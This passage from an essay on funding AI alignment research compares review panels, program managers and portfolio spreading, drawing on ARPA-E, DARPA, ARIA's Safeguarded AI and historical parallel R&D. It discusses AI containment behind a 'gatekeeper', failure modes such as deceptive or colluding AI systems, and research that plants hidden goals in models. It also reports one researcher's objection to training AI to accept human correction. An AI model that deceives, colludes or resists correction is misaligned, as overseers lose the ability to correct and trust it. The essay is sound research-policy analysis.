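A second panel would also have disagreed with the first. If ARPA-E's reviewers were as reliable as the Norwegian ones, the rough calculation used for the Alignment Project's shortlist suggests that a second panel of three would have taken 44 to 52 percent of its projects from below the first panel's cutoff. The directors had read the first panel's reviews, which should have brought their choices closer to the panel's than those of people who hadn't, so they did exercise independent judgment. But replacing a panel with a director may change about as many decisions as replacing it with another panel.

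The directors had consistent preferences. Each extra point of average score, on a five-point scale, raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking. A high score from one reviewer also helped, and once Goldstein and Kearney took the highest score into account, the lowest made no clear difference. Directors were willing to back a proposal that one reviewer rated highly even if another rated it poorly, which is also the idea behind golden tickets. Scores for technical merit and likely impact predicted their choices, while scores for the team's qualifications and management plan hardly did.

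Some directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to win than others with the same average score. This may be chance, since Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words and only 2 percent of reviews used "creative".

### Did the low-scoring projects do worse?

Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects a panel would have rejected with those it would have funded, adjusting for program, organization type and award size. The 95 percent intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

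| Outcome | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects below the line (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market activity, such as private investment or a product | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide. Even if low-scoring projects had been 20 percentage points more or less likely to produce a patent application, the study would probably have missed the difference.

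Goldstein and Kearney ran fifteen such comparisons, using the average, lowest and highest scores. Two showed losses. Projects with a very critical reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the outcomes. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in fifteen comparisons, so these are weak evidence that the critics were right.

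Even a precise finding that low-scoring and high-scoring funded projects succeed equally often would not show that directors choose as well as panels. When a director funds a low-scoring proposal, a high-scoring one usually loses its place, and nobody knows what it would have achieved. Suppose 40 percent of the funded projects succeed, whatever their scores. The directors made the portfolio worse if the rejected high-scoring proposals would have succeeded 60 percent of the time, but better if only 20 percent would have succeeded. Goldstein and Kearney would have seen the same results in both cases, and they acknowledge that they can't compare the funded projects with the rejected ones.

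The result also doesn't show that the scores were worthless. Directors may have funded low-scoring proposals only when they saw a strength the reviewers had missed. The two groups could then do equally well even if scores are a good guide to proposals in general. But if the scores were noise, a lottery would have done as well as the directors.

The longest-running projects had started only six years before the study ended, and Goldstein and Kearney expect ARPA-E's full effect on the energy system to take decades. They cite other research finding that ARPA-E's projects produced more patents and publications than work funded by other parts of the Energy Department. That is encouraging for the model as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the directors' choices from the effect of their active management.

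The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed ARPA-E in 2017 and found the directors' independence essential to its success. Goldstein and Kearney's analysis began as consulting work for that assessment, so the assessment is not separate support for their results. Kearney is also an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

### Knowledge or favoritism?

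A program manager who can overrule reviewers can use knowledge that reviewers lack, or can favor old friends. Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy tried to distinguish the two in *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (2025), a preliminary analysis of data on DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They called an organization "connected" if a manager of one of its projects had worked or studied there. For example, the software company Kitware became connected in 2018, when it won funding for a project managed by a former employee.

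Connected organizations received about 28 percent more money a year. They later applied for more patents, and subsequent patents cited theirs more often. These advantages remained after Ebrahimi and colleagues adjusted for each organization's earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding. They conclude that managers know things about their former colleagues' abilities that a track record doesn't show.

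Some details fit this explanation. The advantage was clearest among privately owned companies, which outsiders know least about. It also came mainly from managers with a background in industry, whose connections were associated with 6 to 11 percent more relevant patents and 25 to 35 percent more citations. Projects that an organization had started before its connection appeared did no better than others. If connected organizations were simply better at everything, those earlier projects should have done well too.

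But the study may overstate how well the managers chose. Its main comparisons of patents don't adjust for the size of the current grant, so the extra money could explain some of the extra patents. Ebrahimi and colleagues matched patents to projects by industry, so a large company's unrelated inventions can count. They also treated an organization as connected in all its later projects, even under a manager with no tie to it.

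Favoritism may also have been common among the biggest recipients. The top 20 organizations received about half of DARPA's money. Those with connections received significantly more than others but were no better at innovating than the average recipient outside the top 20.

A manager can have an excellent average record and still do favors. Suppose she gives two grants to her old laboratory and one to a rival. The old laboratory's first grant leads to ten patents, and its second, which is a favor, leads to two. The rival gets five patents from its grant and would have got four more from a second. Her choices look good on average, because the old laboratory produces six patents per grant and the rival five, but giving the rival the second grant instead of doing the favor would have produced two more patents. To find such favors, researchers would have to compare the last grant each organization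 received rather than the averages.

Conflicts of interest would be a bigger problem in alignment because the field is small. Someone qualified to run an interpretability program has probably worked with several of the likely applicants. When an ARPA-E director has a conflict of interest, another director handles that proposal. In alignment, the same rule would often exclude the person who knows most about the applicant. A program could ask the manager with the conflict for a written opinion, show it to the reviewers, and let a colleague decide.

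### When NIH staff overrule reviewers

*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) compares reviewers with officials more directly, using NIH fellowships for recent doctoral graduates. Reviewers score the applicants, but NIH staff can fund a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. The reviewers' recommendations identified researchers who would later succeed more often than the staff's discretionary choices did.

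This doesn't contradict the ARPA-E results, because the jobs are very different. NIH staff were choosing early-career applicants for fellowships, which have no technical target that a lower-scoring applicant might be uniquely able to reach. Staff may also have made exceptions for good reasons other than the applicant's prospects, such as supporting a neglected subject. Still, the study suggests that officials don't make better choices just because they can overrule a panel. If the DARPA model works, it is probably because the manager is an expert with a specific goal and will go on to run the projects.

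Exceptions are also hard to defend when nobody has to explain them. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that, in one sample of applications scored between the 35th and 59th percentiles, NIH institutes funded about 119 from white researchers and none from Black researchers. Awards in that range are mostly exceptions. Black researchers submit about 1.5 percent of all applications, so even without bias they would be expected to receive only about two of these awards, and zero could be chance. Without recorded reasons, though, the institutes would find it hard to prove that it was chance.

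Some scientists defend peer review mainly because it protects research from politics. Ginexi, drawing on 22 years as an NIH program officer, warns in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that the government is restructuring a system built on the principle that scientists decide what research gets done. The governments and AI companies behind a pooled alignment effort could more easily pressure one manager than a panel whose members they don't employ.

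### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has given one person a free hand over a large alignment program. The program, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to make powerful AI useful without trusting it. The AI would stay inside a secure facility and design narrower systems, for example to help run an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would let a system out only if it came with mathematical guarantees that it met a safety specification. Dalrymple hoped that a working example would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

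The program had three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning to make AI good at using them, and applications. ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the budget, on the machine-learning part, all of it going to one nonprofit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, then opened the competition to everyone in June 2025.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required 30 to 50 pages by 1 October, with up to ten on the technical plan and up to forty on the organization's mission, governance, security and finances. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

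ARIA canceled the award and explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November. The decision seems to have come earlier, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had told two colleagues he would probably choose no winner. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, showed the same trend. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop.

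ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop it. They agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea in a call.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the applications part, though it let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over. Ammann had worked on the program since before its launch and was one of the two colleagues in the conversation about canceling the award.

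*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, reports that the £18 million went to the proof tools. It gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to verify important software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. The current funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles while another team tries to break it. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

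### Was canceling the award a good decision?

The decision was fast. A coalition like the Alignment Project's might have made the award anyway because it had promised to. ARIA could also immediately move the money to work its director now thought more valuable.

The technical reason was plausible. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit without help, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If general models improve that quickly, a small nonprofit has little chance of staying ahead of them. Writing software differs from proving it correct, but a computer can check the answers to both, which makes it easier to train models to do them.

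However, most of the application was about the organization. ARIA had wanted a nonprofit with strong security and a board that answered to the public interest, and better models from AI companies don't provide that. The case for canceling this part is that a secure facility matters less if people can get equally dangerous AI elsewhere. A critic could reply that the world would then need one trustworthy developer even more. ARIA has not said how it weighed these arguments.

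Some of the burden of ARIA's flexibility fell on applicants. Teams had spent months on bids and had asked other funders for millions of pounds, and those outside the first phase had no grant to cover the work. Good teams may hesitate to prepare a long bid for a manager who can cancel at the last moment. A shorter first stage would reduce that burden.

The backers of a pooled alignment effort might also dislike how the program's focus changed. It still pays for tools that help people supervise AI research, but its main application is now the security of other systems. ARIA could accept that change because it is a single agency with a broad mission. A foundation that had joined an alignment fund to prevent a loss of control over AI might reasonably want its money back.

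Dalrymple's views have changed even more than the program. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 percent, down from more than 70 percent in 2022. He thinks some recent models are becoming wise, and he objects to training AI simply to accept human correction. His views began to shift in 2025, the year ARIA canceled the award. ARIA didn't cite the shift as a reason for canceling, and outsiders can't tell whether it played any part.

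People should change their minds when they see new evidence, and Dalrymple did so openly. But when one person directs a program, a change in that person's outlook can redirect all the money at once, whereas on a panel of nine it would change one vote.

### DARPA's successes and its hiring

DARPA has spent billions of dollars over more than sixty years, so it would have produced some great successes under almost any system of selection. Supporters of its model often point to the internet and GPS, which both grew out of research the agency funded, but the programs that achieved nothing are less well known. Supporters of peer review can name great successes too.

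Fuchs (2019), who studies DARPA, thinks a large-scale causal evaluation is hard to achieve, because one success can justify many failures and nobody can measure one-in-a-thousand ideas in time for a political decision. If one project in a thousand transforms its field, a fund with 60 projects has about a 6 percent chance of backing one. A manager who doubled each project's odds would raise this to about 11 percent. Either way, the backers would most likely see no such success and would learn almost nothing about the manager.

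Admirers usually credit DARPA's success to its autonomy, small size and short staff terms. Yerger's *A Case Study on DARPA* examines these factors to judge whether the agency deserves its reputation. The Defense Department can also buy what DARPA's research produces, an advantage that is harder to copy. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that many observers think the real development of a DARPA invention begins when its maker wins a large military contract. An alignment program has no such customer, so it would have to persuade AI companies to adopt methods that may make their products slower or more expensive.

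The model also depends on finding people who can judge very different kinds of work. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, led programs on understanding human intelligence, finding minerals with digitized maps and predicting crises, according to Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. DARPA has about 100 managers, so it can tolerate a few poor appointments. A fund the size of the Alignment Project might have only one or two, so a single poor appointment could waste most of the budget.

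Fixed terms limit the damage and can push managers to act. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA manager who has led ARIA since February 2026, says in ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) that a time limit "accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". ARIA's program directors usually serve three years and can extend by two. Even five years is too short to see an eight-year theory agenda through, and a manager who wants results before leaving has a reason not to start one.

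Dalrymple's account suggests that urgency and formal power are not always enough to make a manager stop. He had come to doubt that the award was worth making, but he still planned to finish the competition until a colleague asked the question. ARPA-style agencies let their managers stop work, but they may also need someone whose job is to ask regularly whether the manager would start the same work today.

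### What a manager could do for an alignment program

A pooled effort gains most from a program manager when an agenda needs several pieces of work that fit together. In interpretability, for example, one team could plant hidden goals in models, other teams could build rival tools for finding them, and a manager could drop the tools that kept failing. A panel that scores each proposal separately would have trouble assembling such a program. A manager has less to coordinate when funding unrelated theory projects, and the case for overruling specialist reviewers is weaker.

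The backers would have to agree on the goal first and then stay out of individual awards. That may be difficult for a coalition like the Alignment Project's, in which each funder could score applications by its own criteria. The CERN-for-AI blueprint also includes program directors, so a larger international program would face the same question.

The program could keep outside reviews even if the manager doesn't have to follow them. Reviewers would submit scores before learning the manager's opinion, and the manager would briefly explain in writing each departure from the reviewers' ranking. The funders could then check whether the exceptions mostly favored the manager's former colleagues or one favorite theory.

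They could also collect the evidence that ARPA-E lacks. If a manager controlled 50 awards, the program could award another five by lottery among proposals that reviewers scored highly but the manager rejected. After several rounds, it could compare those projects with the low-scoring ones the manager had chosen. Both groups would have to receive the same amount of help after the award, or the comparison would measure the effect of that help as well as the manager's judgment.

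## How widely should the money be spread?

Panels, lotteries and program managers can all choose projects once each agenda has a budget, but someone has to set those budgets first. A program that expects most agendas to fail could spend nearly all its money on the agenda it favors or divide the money among several. A simple model shows when dividing it helps.

### A model with two agendas

Agenda A has a 40 percent chance of being workable, agenda B has a 20 percent chance, and the program has ten units of money. If an agenda isn't workable, no amount of money helps. If it is, each unit has a 26 percent chance of producing a solution, provided earlier units haven't already done so. An agenda that is workable with probability q and receives x units then succeeds with probability

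q(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how fast the research responds to money. A 26 percent chance per unit corresponds to k = 0.3.

If A gets all ten units, it succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − e^(−3)), or 0.380. With seven units for A and three for B, A's chance falls to 0.351 and B's is 0.119. If the agendas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.649 × 0.881), or 0.428. The split lowers A's chance by about three percentage points but adds almost eight from the cases where B succeeds and A doesn't.

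Spreading helps here because each unit spent on A without success lowers the chance that A is workable. A workable agenda would probably produce something after a few units. After a little more than three units without success, the chance that A is workable has fallen from 40 percent to 20, and A looks no better than B. A program with only three units should therefore spend them all on A.

The result changes if B can work only where A can, for instance because both rely on the same assumption about how models learn. The same split then gives 0.366, which is worse than funding A alone. If both agendas are certainly workable, the faster one should get everything, and if they are equally fast, the split makes no difference.

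| Units for A and B | Independent | B workable only if A is | Both certainly workable, B slower (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.950 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.428 | 0.366 | 0.933 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.418 | 0.345 | 0.918 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.865 |

Spreading the money helps because an agenda may not be workable at any budget, and it helps only if another agenda might work in that case. Diminishing returns, a common argument for spreading, are not enough. In the last column, returns to A diminish and spreading still does worse.

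Most real pairs of agendas probably fall between full independence and full dependence. In this example, the 7–3 split beats funding A alone as long as A is unworkable in at least 14 percent of the cases where B is workable. B doesn't have to be very promising, but it does need some chance of working when A doesn't.

The exact shares matter less. An even split lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point compared with 7–3. Spreading the money also protects against bad estimates. If the experts had the two agendas backwards, and B was the one with the 40 percent chance, the chance of success would be 0.190 with A alone funded and 0.371 with the 7–3 split. Since review scores predict results poorly, this protection may be the better reason to spread the money.

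A pooled effort should base its spread on everyone's combined spending. If AI companies have already put seven units into agenda A, an effort with three units should give them all to agenda B. The field's portfolio would then be balanced, even though the effort itself funded only one agenda.

### Which alignment agendas would fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. These include sudden jumps in AI ability, early deception, collusion between AI systems, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

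Three of the techniques are closely related. Developers can train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the imperfect guidance of a weaker supervisor that they hope the model will outperform. All five conditions that threaten training on human ratings also threaten the other two techniques. Funding all three might show which works best, but it would offer little protection if their shared assumptions were wrong.

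Debate is a better match for representation engineering, an interpretability method that finds and alters patterns in a model's internal state that are linked to concepts such as honesty. Deception could defeat representation engineering but should be less of a problem for debate. Collusion could defeat debate but not representation engineering. The only listed weakness they share is that a model might generalize dangerously from its training. The paper therefore recommends much more research on combining them.

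Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no weakness in common under the same ratings. They could still fail together if two different problems occurred at once. A model might learn to deceive early, which could defeat representation engineering, while companies refuse to use Scientist AI because it performs worse. A funder that only counts shared weaknesses will overlook such combinations. The ratings are also tentative, and they cover only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely it is to do so.

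The paper suggests that publicly funded programs are better placed than companies to pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because they don't risk losing customers to a faster rival. This fits the argument about combined spending. Companies already pay for training methods that make their products more useful, so a pooled effort can add more by funding safer methods that are expensive to use, if it can persuade companies to adopt them.

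### Agendas that need each other

The model assumes that one success is enough. If safety requires both A and B to succeed, funding only A gives no chance of safety. If the agendas are independent, the chance that both succeed is 4.2 percent with a 7–3 split and 4.8 percent with an even split, the highest of any split. A gets no extra money for being twice as likely to be workable, because its success would be worthless without B's.

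The value of interpretability research may depend partly on other agendas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports more work on it, but expects it mainly to strengthen some other plan for controlling what an AI system aims at. If so, a program that funded only interpretability might succeed by its own standards and still have no such plan to use its tools on. Before comparing two agendas, a funder should ask whether the success of one would make the other more or less valuable.

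### Agendas with a minimum size

Some research achieves nothing until a team has enough people and equipment. If each agenda in the example needs one unit for setup, the 7–3 split still beats funding A alone, by 0.394 to 0.373. If setup takes two units, no split does better than funding A alone, which gives 0.364 compared with 0.346 for the 7–3 split.

With a larger budget, spreading the money is better again. If the fund has twenty units and the setup cost is still two, giving A twelve and B eight yields a 0.484 chance of success, compared with 0.398 if A gets everything. A small fund may therefore be right to specialize even if a large one should not.

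The minimum funding needed to start an agenda probably varies a lot. A few theorists can start work with salaries and an office, while experiments on large models also need engineers and a lot of computing power. If an agenda needed £5 million to get started, the Alignment Project's £27 million could have started five at most. But its grants of up to £1 million could help agendas that other funders had already brought to that level.

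### Parallel development and the division of labor

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied this problem in the 1950s. The Air Force was developing missiles and other weapons that nobody had built before, and the economists doubted that planners could pick the best design at the start. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended pursuing several designs when planners wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

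Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, adds that Nelson thought time pressure was essential, because a program with plenty of time should do more basic research before it develops anything. Lenfle also reports RAND's finding that the benefit of extra attempts falls quickly after the third or fourth.

That number suits attempts with a fairly good chance of success. If each has an independent 30 percent chance, the first adds 30 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, and the fifth adds only 7. If each has a 5 percent chance, the tenth still adds about 3 points, so someone who is pessimistic about every alignment agenda has reason to fund more of them. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts also rises as each gets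 cheaper.

Alignment research meets Nelson's first two conditions and probably the one about time pressure. It meets the third if early experiments cost much less than applying a method to the most capable models. A program could then pay for many early studies and narrow the list of methods as results came in.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether scientists would divide themselves among competing methods without a planner. In his main example, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and all agree that X-rays are more promising. Each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, so nobody tries building models, which would have worked.

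Kitcher used the same formula as the model above but assumed that at most one method could succeed, which makes spreading the money more attractive. Under that assumption, the best division would be about 6.2 units for A and 3.8 for B.

Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. Everyone who works on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so some chemists leave the crowded method to face fewer rivals. If both methods respond quickly to extra workers, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the methods' chances, with two-thirds on A and one-third on B. Selfish scientists can therefore serve their field better than scientists who all follow the best evidence.

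Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, arguing that it helps divide resources well among research programs. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defense makes strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the custom discourages people from checking them.

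The objection matters more in alignment, where checking an answer is especially hard. Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognize a correct answer. If they can't, nobody knows who should get the prize. If researchers compete for citations instead, they have reason to join a popular agenda, so a funder can't count on ambition to spread them across agendas.

Kitcher also found that selfish scientists can get stuck with their current methods. If a new method needs many workers before it shows promise, one person who switches to it gains nothing, so nobody switches. A laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole team. A pooled effort could do the same by funding several teams in a neglected agenda at once.

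### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb program is the standard example of parallel research. Its leaders needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and in May 1942 they were considering four ways to get them. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible because they couldn't tell which was most promising. James Conant, one of them, warned that by dropping a method early "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Later that year he talked colleagues out of relying only on electromagnetic separation.

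Many scientists originally expected the centrifuge to outperform the other methods. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* explains that by the fall of 1942 an experimental machine was achieving only 60 percent of the separation that theory predicted, and a full-scale model kept breaking down. In November, the leaders left the centrifuge out of their plans for full-scale plants.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending on the other routes up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

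| Route | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |

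These four routes took about three-quarters of the project's $1.9 billion. By the spring of 1944 they hadn't produced a usable combination of material and bomb design. None of the uranium methods enriched the material enough, and the planned plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another, would have fizzled because plutonium was less stable than expected.

The project's leaders solved the uranium problem by connecting the rival plants. They added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier passed over, and eventually fed its output to the gaseous diffusion plant, whose output went to the electromagnetic plant. For plutonium, they moved most of the Los Alamos laboratory onto implosion, a design that a small group had been developing as a backup. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches or add new ones as well as choose between them. The two-agenda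 model leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the value of spreading the money.

However, the Manhattan Project had almost unlimited money. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, said that if one method was good and another promising, he would build both, because time mattered more than money. A program with a fixed budget can't follow that rule. The project, like DARPA's successes, is also better known than the programs that failed.

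### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates. Two used messenger RNA, two used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions, and two used proteins. If one technology failed, four candidates would remain, and if one company failed, another would still be testing the same technology. The first large contracts totaled roughly $11 billion, much of it for doses ordered before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

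Messenger RNA was in some ways the least likely to succeed, as no regulator had ever approved a vaccine that used it. Both mRNA candidates won US authorization in December 2020, ahead of the other four. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022. AstraZeneca's never won US authorization, though other countries used it widely, and Sanofi and GSK's arrived too late to matter much.

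The potential benefits were large enough to justify those contracts even if several vaccines failed. Getting vaccines to Americans three months sooner may have been worth about $360 billion, more than thirty times the contracts' value. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) argues that governments should pay for vaccine factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still giving companies some reward for speed. A company that expects its vaccine to fail has little reason to build a factory early with its own money. Similarly, a researcher will avoid an agenda that is unlikely to work if its failure would end their funding, so an alignment program that wants people to try such agendas has to reward good work even on those that fail.

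### Spreading without a test of success

Vaccine makers compared infections among tens of thousands of volunteers who received either a vaccine or a placebo. The atomic bomb's designers could measure their uranium's enrichment, and they tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. Alignment has no comparable test for systems more capable than people, which weakens the case for spreading money across many agendas.

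The 0.428 in the two-agenda model is the chance that at least one method works. If developers can use only one method and can't tell which works, they will choose A's, since A is more likely to be right. B's method would then go unused even if it worked, and A's would work with probability 0.351 after the 7–3 split, compared with 0.380 if A had received all the money.

Better tests would change this. Spending one unit on a perfectly reliable test, six on A and three on B would give a 0.413 chance of finding and using a working method. No alignment test is likely to be that good, but research on testing deserves its own share of the budget because it can raise the value of every agenda.

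Developers could also use several methods together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, any one of which can prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together. If the methods are compatible, the two-agenda program's figure returns to 0.428, even if developers don't know which method worked.

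Some alignment methods should be easy to combine. Developers can apply human ratings, AI ratings and representation engineering to the same model with today's training process. Debate and iterated amplification assume a different process, in which a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs new training methods and a new design. The methods that are easiest to combine are therefore mostly those that share the most weaknesses, so for real protection a program should also pay for experiments on combining unlike methods.

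### A few large grants or many small ones?

Research on grant size generally favors spreading money widely. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied Canadian university researchers in three disciplines and found that those with more money had somewhat more impact, measured by papers and citations, but less impact per dollar. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed 92 papers and found that the arguments mostly favored smaller grants to more people. Many of the empirical studies also found that returns leveled off or diminished as grants grew.

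This is reasonable evidence against giving a few famous laboratories most of the money. But citations may not reflect the value of an expensive experiment that only a large team could do, and researchers with large grants may work on different problems from those with small ones.

The studies also compare grant sizes, which is a different question from how many agendas to fund. A program could give 60 small grants to teams that all rely on the same assumption, or six large grants to unrelated agendas. The first portfolio would look more diverse, but all of it could fail if the shared assumption were wrong.

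### Is spreading a refusal to judge?

Critics of broad portfolios suspect that funders spread money to avoid telling anyone that their agenda is bad. The model supports part of this complaint. If a program added eight agendas with a 1 percent chance each to A and B, and gave one unit to each of the ten, its chance of success would be about 17 percent, less than half the chance from funding A alone. Small errors in the shares reduce the chance of success only slightly, but funding many weak agendas reduces it a lot.

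In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that most alignment plans ignore the "sharp left turn", his term for the possibility that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. He would be more hopeful about a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas", even if he doubted each one. A hundred independent agendas with a 1 percent chance each would give a 63 percent chance that at least one works. If they all depended on one assumption with a 20 percent chance of being true, that chance could not exceed 20 percent.

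Many researchers reject Soares's premise, but a funder can use the argument without settling the dispute. If it thinks Soares might be right, it should fund some agendas that could work if he is, and it can still fund others that would work only if he is wrong.

Before adding an agenda, a program should write down the conditions under which the new agenda would work while those already in the portfolio fail, and how likely those conditions are. It should also estimate the smallest useful budget. An agenda whose supporters can't describe such conditions may still deserve money because it strengthens another agenda or improves testing, but it shouldn't be funded for the sake of diversity.

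## When should an agenda be dropped or expanded?

The portfolio model divides all the money at the start. A real program can spend some of it, see the results and then move the rest. An early grant may therefore be worth making for the information it provides, even if it is unlikely to produce a solution.

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Suppose one machine has paid out 60 times in 100 plays and another has paid out once in two plays. The gambler should choose the first if she has one play left, but if she has 1,000, she should test the second further, because if she found that it pays out 80 percent of the time, she could play it hundreds more times. Research funders have a similar problem, because a funder that drops an agenda also stops paying for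 the evidence that could show that dropping it was a mistake.

### Why a long shot can deserve the first try

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979. In his version, each option costs something to test, the test reveals what the option is worth, and the searcher ends up using only the best option found. Weitzman gave each option a score z, which is the value of a fallback that would make the test only just worth its cost:

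cost of the test = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the option's uncertain value and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The searcher tests the option with the highest score first, and stops when the best option found so far is worth more than the score of every untested one.

Suppose methods A and B each cost £2 million to test. A is equally likely to be worth £6 million or £10 million. B has a 20 percent chance of being worth £30 million and is otherwise worthless. After the cost of the test, A is worth £6 million on average and B only £4 million. But the program should test B first because it has the higher score, which is the fallback value at which the expected gain from testing a method just covers the cost. A's score is £6 million, since testing it with that fallback gives a one in two chance of gaining £4 million more. B's score is £20 million, since testing it with that fallback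 gives a one in five chance of gaining £10 million more.

If the program tests B first and B works, it stops and saves the cost of testing A. If B fails, A is still available. This order gains £8.8 million on average. Starting with A gains £8.4 million, because B is worth testing even after A's better result, so the program always pays for both tests.

Alignment research fits Weitzman's assumptions only loosely, because one test seldom settles an agenda's value and a result in one agenda can change the prospects of another. The rule also assumes there is time to test the second option. A program with time for only one test should choose A.

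### Giving up too soon

In 1954 a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living there. The stain it used showed the relevant species poorly, but the study was large and careful, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory about 30 years later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

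The philosopher Zollman (2007) used a bandit model to study how a field can make this kind of mistake even when each researcher behaves sensibly. In the model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, without knowing which is better. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better and sees her own results and those of some colleagues. If everyone sees an unlucky run of results for the new treatment, they may all return to the old one and stop producing evidence about the new one. If each doctor sees only two neighbors' results, a few are more likely to keep using the new treatment until its advantage shows. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

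Zollman's 2010 version, which allowed a wider range of beliefs, gave the same result. It also showed that stubbornness can stop a group from abandoning a good theory. But a group whose members are both isolated and very stubborn may never agree, so disagreement helps if it lasts a while and then ends.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Having fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, having fewer connections only slowed the researchers down.

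Zollman set the new treatment's success rate at 50.1 percent. At that rate, it would succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 46 percent of 1,000-patient trials. At 55 percent, this would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 such trials, so a misleading result would hardly ever start to spread.

Alignment has few researchers and noisy evidence, so it is closer than most of medicine to the range where Zollman's result holds. That still isn't a good reason to keep results secret. In the model, the harm occurs when everyone stops collecting evidence about the better option, and a funder can prevent that by paying a few teams to continue while everyone still reads all the results. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, also find that reducing connections is only one of several ways to avoid settling on a theory too early. Anthropic kept producing new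 evidence about sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's team moved away from them.

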